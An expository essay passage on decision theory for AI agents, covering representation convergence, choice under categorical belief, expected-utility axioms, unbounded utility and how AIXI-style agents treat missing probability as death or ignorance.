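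To test this, Huh and colleagues gave a set of pictures to vision models and their captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model represented as most similar, then measured the share that appeared on both models' lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a thousand items, unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.01, so this is well above chance but far from a shared ontology. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

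Gröger and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. For example, they have more layers, and comparing more pairs of layers raises the best score by chance. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then measuring how much similarity remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend towards greater similarity in several measures that compare whole representations. Larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

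On this evidence, two large models may both place a spaniel near a terrier without agreeing on how animals as a whole relate to vehicles. Gröger and colleagues therefore claimed convergence only for local neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that Gröger and colleagues' correction may itself have removed the broader trend, because of how it handles the maximum over layers, and concluded that global convergence is still an open question.

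Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds overwhelming evidence that representations converge, but no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests more modestly that models converge on the statistical structure that generates their data. If so, part of the agreement could come from the data, since people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions.

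Even if two models agreed strongly about neighbours, their ontologies could still differ in many ways. For example, both could place the same orbits close together even if only one represented a force. Most of these tests also use pictures and text, which don't show how a model expects the world to respond to an action. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have barely begun to study convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent needs for planning.

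## What an agent with categorical beliefs can want and decide

An agent can draw every distinction that matters to its goals without representing how likely each possibility is. In the simplest form of categorical belief, the agent sorts possible worlds into those it has ruled out and those that are still live. It believes whatever is true in all the live worlds, rejects whatever is false in all of them, and leaves everything else open. It does not rank the live worlds by likelihood. This limits both what the agent can want and how it can choose.

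### Order without strength

The traveller measured how much she liked Bangkok by comparing it with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she can only distinguish what is possible from what isn't, she can't represent the lottery's odds. She knows only that the ticket may lead to Cardiff or to Amsterdam. She can still turn it down and go to Bangkok, but we can't tell from that choice whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff, or barely prefers it to Amsterdam and hates taking chances.

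Economists call preferences *ordinal* if they only rank the options, and *cardinal* if the sizes of the gaps between options also have meaning. The traveller's preferences are now ordinal. Her attitude to risk also loses its usual meaning. A risk-averse person prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral person is indifferent because both options are worth £50 on average. Without probabilities, the traveller can't calculate an average to compare with the certain £50.

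She might still feel that one gap is bigger than another, or pay more to cross it. But she couldn't infer from this how to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

### Choosing by the best and worst outcomes

The best-known theorem about such choices dates from 1972. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) considers an agent that has no fixed list of states of the world and no information favouring one state over another. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates Arrow and Hurwicz's four axioms. An option assigns an outcome to each of a finite number of states, and the agent picks the best options from a menu.

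- Consistency: if some options drop off the menu and at least one of the best remains, the best options on the shorter menu are exactly the old best ones that are still there.
- Symmetry: relabelling the states or the options makes no difference.
- Repeated states: if every option has the same outcome in one state as in another, deleting one of the two states makes no difference.
- Dominance: if an option is among the best, so is any other option on the menu whose outcome is at least as good in every state.

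An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks options solely by their best and worst outcomes, and improving either outcome never lowers an option's rank.

A small example shows why. Suppose a woman distinguishes only rainy days from dry ones. Ticket A pays £20 if tomorrow is rainy and £10 if it is dry, and ticket B pays the reverse. By symmetry, she is indifferent between them. Now suppose she divides dry days into windy and still ones:

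| Ticket | Rainy | Dry and windy | Dry and still |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £10 | £10 |
| B | £10 | £20 | £20 |
| C | £20 | £20 | £10 |

The axiom about repeated states makes A and B equally good. C is B with the rainy-day and still-day payments swapped, so B and C are equally good, and therefore so are A and C. A ticket that pays £20 on a rainy day, £15 on a windy one and £10 on a still one is at least as good as A and no better than C, so it must be exactly as good as both, and the windy-day payment makes no difference.

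The theorem allows several rules. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and *maximax* picks the option whose best outcome is best. Hurwicz's own rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With a weight of 0.3 on the best outcome, each of these tickets scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13.

As Maskin points out, the theorem still holds if preferences over outcomes are only ordinal, but Hurwicz's average makes no sense. Suppose the traveller must also treat two choices alike whenever their outcomes are ranked in the same way. If she takes Bangkok, the middling outcome, over a ticket that may lead to Cardiff or Amsterdam, she must always take a middling outcome over an option that could turn out better or worse. She has to be cautious every time or bold every time. She can't risk a small loss for a large gain while refusing to risk a large loss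 for a small one, because she has no way to compare the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reached the same result for an agent that doesn't think in terms of states and knows only which outcomes each option might have. Besides consistency, they assume that if every outcome of one option is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first option stays at least as good when both gain the same extra outcome. Suppose Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam. Then "Amsterdam or Bangkok" is at least as good as "Amsterdam", so adding Cardiff to both makes "any of the three" at least as good as "Amsterdam or Cardiff". But "Cardiff" is also at least as good as "Bangkok or Cardiff", so adding Amsterdam to both makes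 "Amsterdam or Cardiff" at least as good as "any of the three". The two options are therefore equally good, and adding Bangkok to "Amsterdam or Cardiff" makes no difference.

### Questioning the axioms

Politeness can lead people to violate consistency. A guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake may take the medium one, but if the large slice has gone, she takes the small one so as not to have the biggest. We can restore consistency by counting "taking the biggest slice" as part of the outcome. The rule of *minimax regret* violates the axiom in a way that is harder to repair. Under this rule, the agent picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in a given state. Adding a new option can therefore change how the old ones compare.

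Symmetry would be absurd for an agent that thought rain more likely than not. Schwarz's *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* shows that it is odd even without explicit probabilities. Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Under maximin, the second person refuses because the worst outcome is losing a penny. Under Hurwicz's rule, she accepts if the best outcome has any noticeable weight. But symmetry requires her to be indifferent between this deal and its reverse, in which she wins the million only if the tetrahedron is there.

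Schwarz concludes that all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible, and that this is why any minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities. A defender of categorical belief would say that the agent should rule the tetrahedron out. That is sensible here, but it doesn't explain when an agent should rule a possibility out.

The axiom about repeated states matters most for ontology, because it stops an agent's choices from depending on how finely it divides the world. An agent without it could follow *Laplace's rule*, which gives every state equal probability and maximises expected utility. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example with two states. One option has utilities of 8 and 2, and the other has 1 and 7, so their averages are 5 and 4. If the agent splits the second state in two, the averages become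 4 and 5 and its preference reverses, even if the distinction has nothing to do with what it cares about.

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks we should give up this axiom. Ticket C pays £10 more than A on a windy day and never pays less, so surely anyone should prefer it. This reasoning relies on *strong dominance*, the principle that we should prefer an option if it is better in some state and worse in none. The argument about the three tickets shows that strong dominance contradicts the other conditions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) also notes that the original axioms are close to inconsistent, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) points out that every rule in Hurwicz's class violates strong dominance.

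An agent using a rule called *leximin* does prefer C. The rule compares the worst outcomes first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. But it counts an outcome once for each state in which it occurs, so its ranking also depends on how the agent divides the world into states. Maskin proved that, under some further conditions, an agent that has ordinal preferences and respects strong dominance must use leximin or its optimistic counterpart, which still limits it to extreme caution or extreme boldness.

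The dependence on how an agent divides the world would be harmless if there were one right way to divide it. Gustafsson suggests distinguishing two states if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, though he expects this to produce an enormous number of states. Schwarz objects that someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, would then bet that the next one isn't black, because there are more ways for a raven to be some other colour. In any case, an agent that follows Laplace's rule no longer chooses on the basis of categorical beliefs, since the rule first assigns it credences.

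### Adding a plausibility ranking

An agent that ranks sets of states by how likely they are has more to go on. It could prefer one act to another whenever the states in which the first does better are together likelier than the states in which the second does better. This rule needs only two orders, one over outcomes and one over sets of states. Suppose there are three states, any two of which are together likelier than the third, and 3 is the best outcome:

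| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Act a beats b in states 1 and 2, b beats c in states 1 and 3, and c beats a in states 2 and 3. The agent therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet found the same cycle in majority voting, with voters in place of states.

A single probability function avoids the cycle. If the states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and we treat the numbers in the table as utilities, the acts are worth 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. If the states are equally probable, all three acts are worth 2.

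Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier, Patrice Perny and Henri Prade studied rules of this kind in *Qualitative decision theory*. They assumed *ordinal invariance*, which roughly means that the choice between two acts depends only on which of them does better in each state. They found that this approach is inconsistent with representing uncertainty by probabilities, and that it requires instead the kind of ranking logicians use to model default reasoning. Dubois, Fargier and Perny showed in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* that ordinal invariance allows only one form of rule. If strict preference must also be transitive, the likelihood ranking has to be the kind used for default reasoning.

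In the simplest such ranking, a set of states is as plausible as its most plausible member, so a set of unlikely states is still unlikely, however many it contains. If the three states are equally plausible, states 1 and 2 together are no more plausible than state 3, and the agent has no preference among a, b and c. If state 1 is the most plausible, it is more plausible than the other two together, and the agent ranks the acts by what happens in state 1.

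Neither result is attractive. In the second case, the agent would accept a bet in which it wins £1 in state 1 and loses its house in states 2 and 3, even if the states had probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Dubois and his co-authors accept that their rules are sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident, and they compare these problems to similar ones in voting theory.

Some theories allow a bad enough outcome to count even if it is unlikely, by assuming that the agent can compare plausibility with value on a common scale. But the agent then needs to judge how implausible a fire must be to offset the loss of a house, which is a large step towards having credences and cardinal utilities.

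### The price of fire insurance

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year, a fire would cost its owner £200,000, and full insurance costs £1,000. The owner is risk-neutral, so the policy is worth 0.01 × £200,000 = £2,000 to her. She should buy it, and will be £1,000 better off on average.

Now suppose she acts on categorical beliefs, and accepts a proposition whenever her evidence makes it more probable than some threshold. What she does depends heavily on where the threshold lies:

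| How she decides | The most she would pay |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with a 1% chance of fire | £2,000 |
| Threshold of 0.95, so she accepts "no fire" | Nothing |
| Threshold of 0.995 and a worst-case rule | Anything below £200,000 |

A homeowner whose threshold for belief is 0.95 rules out a fire, so insurance looks like a waste of money to her at any price. If her threshold is 0.995, she still considers a fire possible, and her worst case without insurance is losing £200,000. A premium of £150,000 a year then looks like a bargain to her, although two years of premiums would cost more than the house.

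Hurwicz's rule can produce the right price for this house. With a weight of 0.99 on the best outcome, she would pay up to 0.01 × £200,000 = £2,000. But she would pay the same to insure a thatched house with a 4% chance of burning, where the policy is worth £8,000, because the weight reflects her general optimism and doesn't change with the risk of fire.

She could instead set a new threshold for each decision. At a premium of £1,000, she should act as if there will be no fire only if her credence in "no fire" exceeds 1 − 1,000/200,000 = 0.995. At a premium of £3,000, the threshold falls to 0.985. These thresholds always give the right answer here, but she needs a credence to use them.

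An agent whose beliefs only sort outcomes into possible and ruled out is also limited in what she can want. She can want to eliminate a danger, but not to make it less likely. Suppose a sprinkler would halve the chance of fire to 0.5%, which would be worth £1,000 a year to a risk-neutral owner without insurance. If her threshold is 0.95, she rules out fire with or without the sprinkler, and if it is 0.999, she considers fire possible either way. Since her beliefs about fire are the same for both houses, she has no reason to prefer the safer one.

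### The lottery paradox

Thresholds cause another problem, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 accepts that it will lose. The agent accepts the same about every other ticket. If it also believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose, which contradicts its belief that one will win. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery.

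We could allow the agent to believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. An agent that represents its beliefs by ruling out worlds can't do this, because once it has ruled out a win for every ticket, it has no worlds left. Allowing this also wouldn't prevent bad decisions. Suppose the agent owns all 1,000 tickets and the prize is £500. If it considers them one at a time, it will sell each for a penny because it believes that ticket will lose, and end up with £10.

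A milder version of the problem affects ordinary reasoning. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, includes an exercise to show that if two premises each have a probability above 0.99, anything that follows from them has a probability above 0.98. Each further premise of this kind reduces the lower bound by another percentage point, so with a hundred premises it reaches zero.

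With a plausibility ranking, the agent can avoid the contradiction by treating all the tickets as equally plausible winners and not believing that any particular one will lose. But the owner's evidence that her house won't burn down (0.99) is weaker than her evidence that a given ticket will lose (0.999). If she is too careful to believe that the ticket will lose, it is hard to see why she should believe that her house won't burn down. And if she doesn't rule out a fire, a worst-case rule will make her overpay for insurance.

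### What categorical beliefs save

Categorical beliefs are attractive mainly because they take much less storage than probabilities. An agent that considers 20 yes-or-no facts has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible worlds, and a full probability function over them needs 1,048,575 numbers (the last follows because they add up to 1). A list that marks each fact as accepted, rejected or open has only 20 entries.

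This comparison is somewhat unfair to probabilities, because the short list can't express every categorical belief. For example, it can't express the belief that an even number of the 20 facts are true, which an agent might hold without having a view on any one of them. The agent would need 1,048,576 yes-or-no marks to be able to represent any set of live worlds. And if the facts are probabilistically independent, 20 numbers are enough to specify the whole probability function.

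Facts usually depend on one another, but an agent can still store far fewer probabilities by recording which facts depend directly on which others. In an example from *Bounded Rationality*, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that there are people in the street. Once we know whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't change how likely it is that there are people in the street. The agent then needs five probabilities for these three facts instead of seven. This method is called a *Bayesian network*, and the savings grow quickly with the number of facts. If each of the 20 facts depends directly on at most two earlier ones, 75 probabilities are enough.

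Even so, working out exact probabilities from such a network is intractable in general, because every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Checking whether a large set of categorical beliefs is consistent is intractable in the same way. Standard theories of both formats assume an agent that doesn't face this difficulty. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. Most people can't do it, although the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic they already accept. A Bayesian agent would know the answer at once, as would an agent that believed everything its beliefs entail.

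Categorical beliefs make reasoning easier when an agent uses them to shrink a problem, but not by themselves. If the agent takes 15 of the 20 facts for granted, only 32 worlds remain, and it can manage the 31 probabilities needed to reason about them. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder defend belief along these lines. On their account, believing something means being disposed to treat it as true in reasoning, though high stakes or other special circumstances can override this. Julia Staffel likewise argues that outright beliefs simplify reasoning by letting people ignore small chances of error.

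An agent can use such shortcuts and still maximise expected utility, as *Bounded Rationality* points out about habits and plans. A woman who insures her house every year out of habit gets the benefit of the policy without calculating anything. Noticing when a shortcut has stopped working is harder, and requires some sense of the odds and the stakes.

Human beings may well have both categorical and graded beliefs. Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) that research in cognitive psychology supports the existence of both kinds, with neither more fundamental than the other. If he is right, saying that someone believes something is not just a rough way of describing her credences. Even so, the insurance example suggests that categorical beliefs alone wouldn't serve her well.

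### Beliefs about probabilities

One reply is that the owner could believe outright that the chance of fire is 1%. She could then work out that the policy is worth £2,000, and she would have a reason to want the sprinkler. The traveller could likewise believe that her ticket has a 3/4 chance of leading to Cardiff, which would let her compare the gaps between cities again. This reply restores most of what categorical agents seemed to lack, but it has a drawback.

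An agent with categorical beliefs about probabilities needs a richer ontology, one that contains probabilities as well as fires and houses. Some of these can be physical chances, such as the chance that an atom will decay in the next hour, but others must concern the agent's evidence. The wiring in the owner's house is already either sound or faulty, so her belief about the probability that it is faulty can only be a belief about how strongly her evidence supports this.

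She also loses much of the simplicity of categorical beliefs. To match an arbitrary probability function over 20 facts, she needs 1,048,575 beliefs about probabilities. She can use the same shortcuts as an agent with credences, but then neither format is simpler. When she smells smoke, she has to replace "1%" with the right new figure, and AGM's principle of giving up as little as possible doesn't determine that figure. She needs beliefs about how likely the smell would be with and without a fire, and a rule for combining them that gives the same answer as Bayesian updating.

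The problem with thresholds can also recur when she applies them to beliefs about probabilities. Suppose her evidence makes it 96% probable that the wiring is sound, in which case the chance of fire is 1%, and 4% probable that it is faulty, in which case the chance is 50%. The overall probability of fire is 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0296, so the policy is worth £5,920. With a threshold of 0.95, she accepts that the chance is 1% and wrongly turns down a policy that costs £5,000. If she rules out neither estimate and prepares for the worse one, she will pay up to £100,000. To value the policy correctly, she has to believe something about the probability of each estimate or about the overall probability of fire.

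Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, argues that an agent with enough categorical beliefs about probabilities wouldn't differ psychologically from one with credences. Her argument rests on the *measure theory* of mental content, which compares propositions to the numbers on a thermometer. Objects were hotter and colder before anyone had a temperature scale, and Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature in different numbers. Similarly, people have complicated dispositions to act and reason, and we use propositions to keep track of them. We can describe the same dispositions as a categorical belief that "the chance of fire is 1%" or as a credence of 0.01 in "there will be a fire". According to Carr, the choice depends on which description is more useful for theory, and neither way of having beliefs is irrational in itself.

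If Carr is right, the limits in this section apply to agents whose dispositions don't track how likely things are, not to every agent we could describe in categorical terms. That seems to be the right way to read the theorems anyway. But her conclusion depends on a disputed theory of mind. Even if it is correct, belief formats can still differ in practice, because two programs could make all the same choices while one used far more memory and time.

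### Vague concepts

In the essay "Why I'm not a Bayesian" (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that categorical beliefs and credences both treat a claim as simply true or false in each possible world, even though most of our everyday concepts are vague. Suppose a cook measures her soup at 55°C and wonders if it is hot. She could accept that it is, reject it or leave the question open, but the soup is a borderline case and she isn't ignorant of anything relevant, so none of these fits. A credence of 0.6 doesn't fit either, since it suggests that there is a hidden fact about whether the soup is hot and that she would bet on it at 3 to 2. Ngo thinks we should allow claims to be true to some degree, so that "the soup is hot" can be partly true.

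The cook can easily avoid this problem with the soup. She can be certain that it is at 55°C, and her utility can rise smoothly with temperature up to the point where the soup burns her tongue, so nothing she wants depends on where "hot" begins. A vague concept does no harm to an agent that can replace it with a precise quantity and care about that instead.

This is much harder with a wish for one's children to be happy or for a friendship to last. These wishes are vague too, but nobody knows which precise quantities lie behind them, or whether there are any. An agent that needs sharp propositions would have to draw a line somewhere, and would then be pursuing a proxy. If it counted a friendship as intact if the two friends spoke once a month, it would be satisfied with a monthly phone call even if they were no longer close.

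## Values that probabilistic beliefs rule out

An agent with credences can want a fire to be less likely, and can work out what insurance against it is worth. But theories of how such an agent should choose rule out some values. Expected utility theory rules out only a few. At the other extreme, the original version of Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism rules out the values of any agent that would rather have nothing happen than something bad.

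### Priorities, incomparable goods and risk

The continuity axiom excludes absolute priorities. For example, a ferry captain might compare routes by the probability of a wreck and look at the timetable only to break ties. A utility function can approximate her ranking but can't match it. If being on time adds at most 1 to a voyage's utility and a wreck subtracts K, then an extra wreck probability of 1/(2K) lowers expected utility by only 0.5, which punctuality can outweigh. Raising K reduces the extra risk that punctuality can outweigh, but never to zero.

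The exceptions disappear if there is a smallest difference in risk. If any two of the captain's routes are either equally risky or differ in risk by at least one in a million, any K above 1,000,000 gives exactly her ranking. Expected utility therefore rules out her absolute priority only if she distinguishes arbitrarily small differences in probability.

The completeness axiom excludes goods that an agent can't compare. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her elderly father and one on a research ship. She prefers neither, but she isn't indifferent, because an extra £100 from the ship wouldn't decide it. We can represent her with one probability function and two utility functions. The first utility function gives the job near her father 9 and the ship 4, and the second gives them 3 and 8. She prefers an option only if both utility functions rank it higher.

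Under uncertainty, a principle that seems reasonable can make such preferences circular. The principle is to prefer one option to another if it is better on one result of a coin toss and either as good or incomparable on the other. Suppose a toss gives her the ship with £100 less on heads and the job near her father with £100 more on tails. By this principle, she should prefer the ship to the toss, and the toss to the job near her father. If we swap the two jobs, by the same reasoning she should prefer the job near her father to the ship. She can avoid the circle by rejecting the principle and comparing expected utilities under each function separately, which leaves the toss incomparable with both jobs.

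Independence excludes some attitudes to how an option's possible results are spread. A utility function can represent ordinary caution about money by making each extra pound count for less, but it can't represent a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. In each choice, the two options differ only in the results assigned to 11% of the probability. The other 89% leads to £1 million under both options in the first choice and to nothing under both options in the second. Under independence, this shared part can't affect the preference.

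As with Emily's mugs, describing the outcomes more finely allows the excluded preference. Someone who gambles away a certain million may feel worse than someone who never had the chance of one. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, £1 million has 1, £5 million has 1.2, and winning nothing after refusing a certain million has −2. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, less than the certain million's 1. In the second choice, the 10% chance of £5 million has 0.12 and the 11% chance of £1 million has 0.11, so one utility function now fits both preferences.

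A mother with one theatre ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to choosing one of them herself. Her preference is consistent with the independence axiom if "Ann got the ticket in a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann got the ticket because her mother picked her". Distinguishing the two requires an ontology that records how an outcome came about.

Redescribing outcomes can also make too many preferences count as consistent. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff could claim that Cardiff after turning down Amsterdam is a different outcome from Cardiff after turning down Bangkok. If every such claim is allowed, the axioms rule out no preferences, so it matters whether the agent really cares about the distinction. Redescription doesn't help with incomparable goods either, because dividing outcomes more finely only creates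 more pairs to compare.

The captain, the woman with two job offers and the people in Allais's example can all have ordinary credences, but the rule for combining credences with values excludes their preferences.

### Wanting more without limit

A utility function is *bounded* if its values all lie between two fixed numbers. If it is unbounded, expected utility can be infinite or undefined. Suppose an agent considers infinitely many hypotheses, gives the nth a probability of 2^−n, and gets a utility of 2^n if it is true. Each hypothesis contributes 2^−n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If this holds whichever action the agent takes, it can't use expected utility to choose between actions. If every second utility were negative, the running total would alternate between 1 and 0, so the expected utility would be undefined.

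Smaller probabilities would solve this particular problem. If hypothesis n had a probability of 4^−n, it would contribute 2^−n, and the contributions would add up to 1. But de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that this remedy is not available to an agent like AIXI. His theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero.
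- Given a program for an environment, the agent could compute some positive number that the environment's probability doesn't fall below. A prior that halves with each extra bit of program length satisfies this.
- Utility depends on the whole unending sequence of the agent's percepts.
- Utility is *computably unbounded*: for any number, a program can find an opening stretch of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility. Every computable utility function without an upper limit has this property.

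Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. It is always undefined if the utility function is computably unbounded in both directions.

The proof relies on short programs being able to specify enormous numbers. A 300-bit program might have a prior probability of about 10^−90, but it can specify a utility of 10^1000. As programs get longer, the largest number they can specify repeatedly exceeds any computable function of their length. Since a computable function limits how fast the probabilities shrink, infinitely many hypotheses have utilities large enough to contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility.

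More evidence doesn't help the agent. The environments in de Blanc's proof reproduce everything the agent has observed so far, so Bayesian updating never lowers their probability. They then deliver a valuable sequence of percepts whatever the agent does, so they contribute the same amount to every policy's expected utility.

De Blanc thought the assumption about percepts was perhaps the most questionable, because it is like assuming that someone cares only about her perceptions of her family. But the difficulty probably doesn't depend on this assumption, because an agent that values each happy person in the world equally can also consider short hypotheses on which the number of happy people is enormous.

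An agent with bounded utility can still always prefer more happy people to fewer, but the bound limits how strong that preference can be. Suppose its utility is 1/2 for 10 billion happy people, 3/4 for 20 billion, 7/8 for 30 billion and so on, approaching 1. Its utility for 100 billion is then 1,023/1,024, or about 0.99902. If the agent has 100 billion for certain, it will refuse any gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up with nobody, even if winning would mean 10^100 happy people, because the gamble is worth less than 0.999. An agent that valued every person equally would accept the gamble for 10^100.

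An agent could keep an unbounded utility function by giving some computable environments zero probability, or by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. With the first approach, it could never learn that it lives in one of those environments, and the second brings back the problem of where to set the threshold. De Blanc's result is a clearer case of beliefs restricting values than the four axioms are, because an agent that keeps to expected utility can't both give every computable environment nonzero probability and have an unbounded utility function.

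### A button that someone presses eventually

Many theories require the utility function to be computable, though de Blanc's theorem does not, and this requirement rules out some bounded values too. To compute the utility of an unending history, a program must be able to estimate it to any desired accuracy after reading a long enough part of the history. The function must therefore be continuous, as in the generalised version of AIXI, so events far enough in the future can make little difference to the utility. This condition is separate from the continuity axiom, which is about preferences over gambles.

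Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. A history is worth 1 if somebody presses the button and 0 if nobody ever does. If a program reads a history in which nobody presses the button, then after some number of days, say 1,000, it has to estimate the utility as close to 0. But it will give the same estimate for a history in which somebody first presses the button on day 1,001, which is worth 1. So no program can compute this utility function.

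The agent can achieve its goal at once by pressing the button, so it has a best policy, unlike an agent whose goal is to press the button as late as possible. But each day, the agent may reason that pressing tomorrow would be just as good, and if it reasons this way every day, it never presses. Researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*.

Demski used the button to argue that reductive utility is too strict in requiring a computable utility function. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, an agent can assign expected utilities directly to propositions, so it doesn't have to evaluate complete histories and only has to compute the expectations it uses.

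For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that nobody will ever press the button, a 1/4 chance that somebody will first press it on day 1, a 1/8 chance that this will happen on day 2, and so on. The expected utility is 1/2. If three days pass without a press, the remaining chance that somebody will press it is 1/16 and the chance that nobody will is still 1/2, before rescaling, so the expected utility falls to (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9. The agent can calculate these expected utilities even though no program can compute the utility of every history.

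Kosoy doubted that this works in general. Suppose a machine picks a computer program at random, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can simulate this machine day by day. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. An agent that believed it was facing such a machine couldn't compute its expected utility either. Demski's approach therefore needs beliefs that make expected utility computable, as well as a different account of utility.

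Kosoy also questioned whether a theory of rational agents needs uncomputable utility functions, since nobody yet fully understands the simpler, computable case. She told Demski that she finds it harder to be confident in detailed claims about human values than in a general theory of rationality. If the best theory excluded some utility functions but left a wide variety, she would first check whether the theory could be loosened, then try to describe human values within its limits. Demski accepted this approach but started from a different theory, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

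This is a reasonable way to treat the button. Few people who care whether an event ever happens in an endless future are completely indifferent to when. A utility function that declined very slowly with time would be continuous and serve most people just as well.

### Death or ignorance

AIXI's probabilities for its next percept can add up to less than 1. This is because its hypotheses are programs that produce percepts, some of these programs stop producing them, and no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance and remove them. A function with this property is a *semimeasure*. Suppose AIXI gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing a green light next and 0.3 to seeing a red one, and considers nothing else possible. How AIXI treats the missing 0.1 affects which values it can have.

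In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

On this reading, an agent's behavior depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose an agent can stay in a room and earn 0.4 at each step, or jump off a cliff and die, which gives 0. It will stay. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying gives −0.6 at each step but death still gives 0, so the agent jumps. Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change an agent's behavior, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Martin and colleagues proved in general that an agent that knows its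 environment tries to avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if they run from −1 to 0.

They also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it survives, however dangerous its environment is. Under a hypothesis with a 10% chance of death at each step, AIXI has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 steps. If it survives them, it will therefore shift most of its credence to safer hypotheses. But it may still think that some action it has never tried would be fatal.

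*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, suggests treating the missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of death. When a program stops producing percepts, it has failed to make a prediction, which is different from predicting the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. Under this reading, the agent's belief is the set of all probability functions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example, the missing 0.1 could go to green, to red, or partly to each.

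They evaluate a policy under such beliefs using the *Choquet integral*, a generalisation of expected value. It adds up, over all levels of utility, the agent's belief that it will get at least that much. Suppose a green light leads to a utility of 10 and a red light to 4. The agent is certain of getting at least 4, and has a belief of 0.6 that it will get 10, so the integral is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6. This is what the agent would expect if the missing 0.1 all went to the red light. In general, the Choquet integral of a semimeasure like this equals the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility.

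The two readings allow different utility functions:

| | Death | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Which histories have utilities of their own? | Those that stop and those that never end | Only those that never end |
| What is a history worth if it breaks off? | Whatever the utility function gives it | As much as its worst possible continuation |
| Can breaking off be better than continuing badly? | Yes | Not better than the worst continuation |

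The death reading is more permissive because it allows any continuous utility function over both histories that break off and histories that continue forever. Some of the resulting expected utilities are not Choquet integrals. The agent that jumps off the cliff is possible only on this reading. If the missing probability represents ignorance instead, and rewards range from −1 to 0, the agent treats a history that breaks off as one that continues with a reward of −1 forever, so it has no reason to want its history to break off. Subtracting 1 from every reward then doesn't change the agent's preferences, as one would expect.

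An agent that interprets the gap as ignorance could still prefer death to agony, but only by representing death as an unending history of blank percepts and giving that history a higher utility than one of agony. It can't give the gap itself such a utility.

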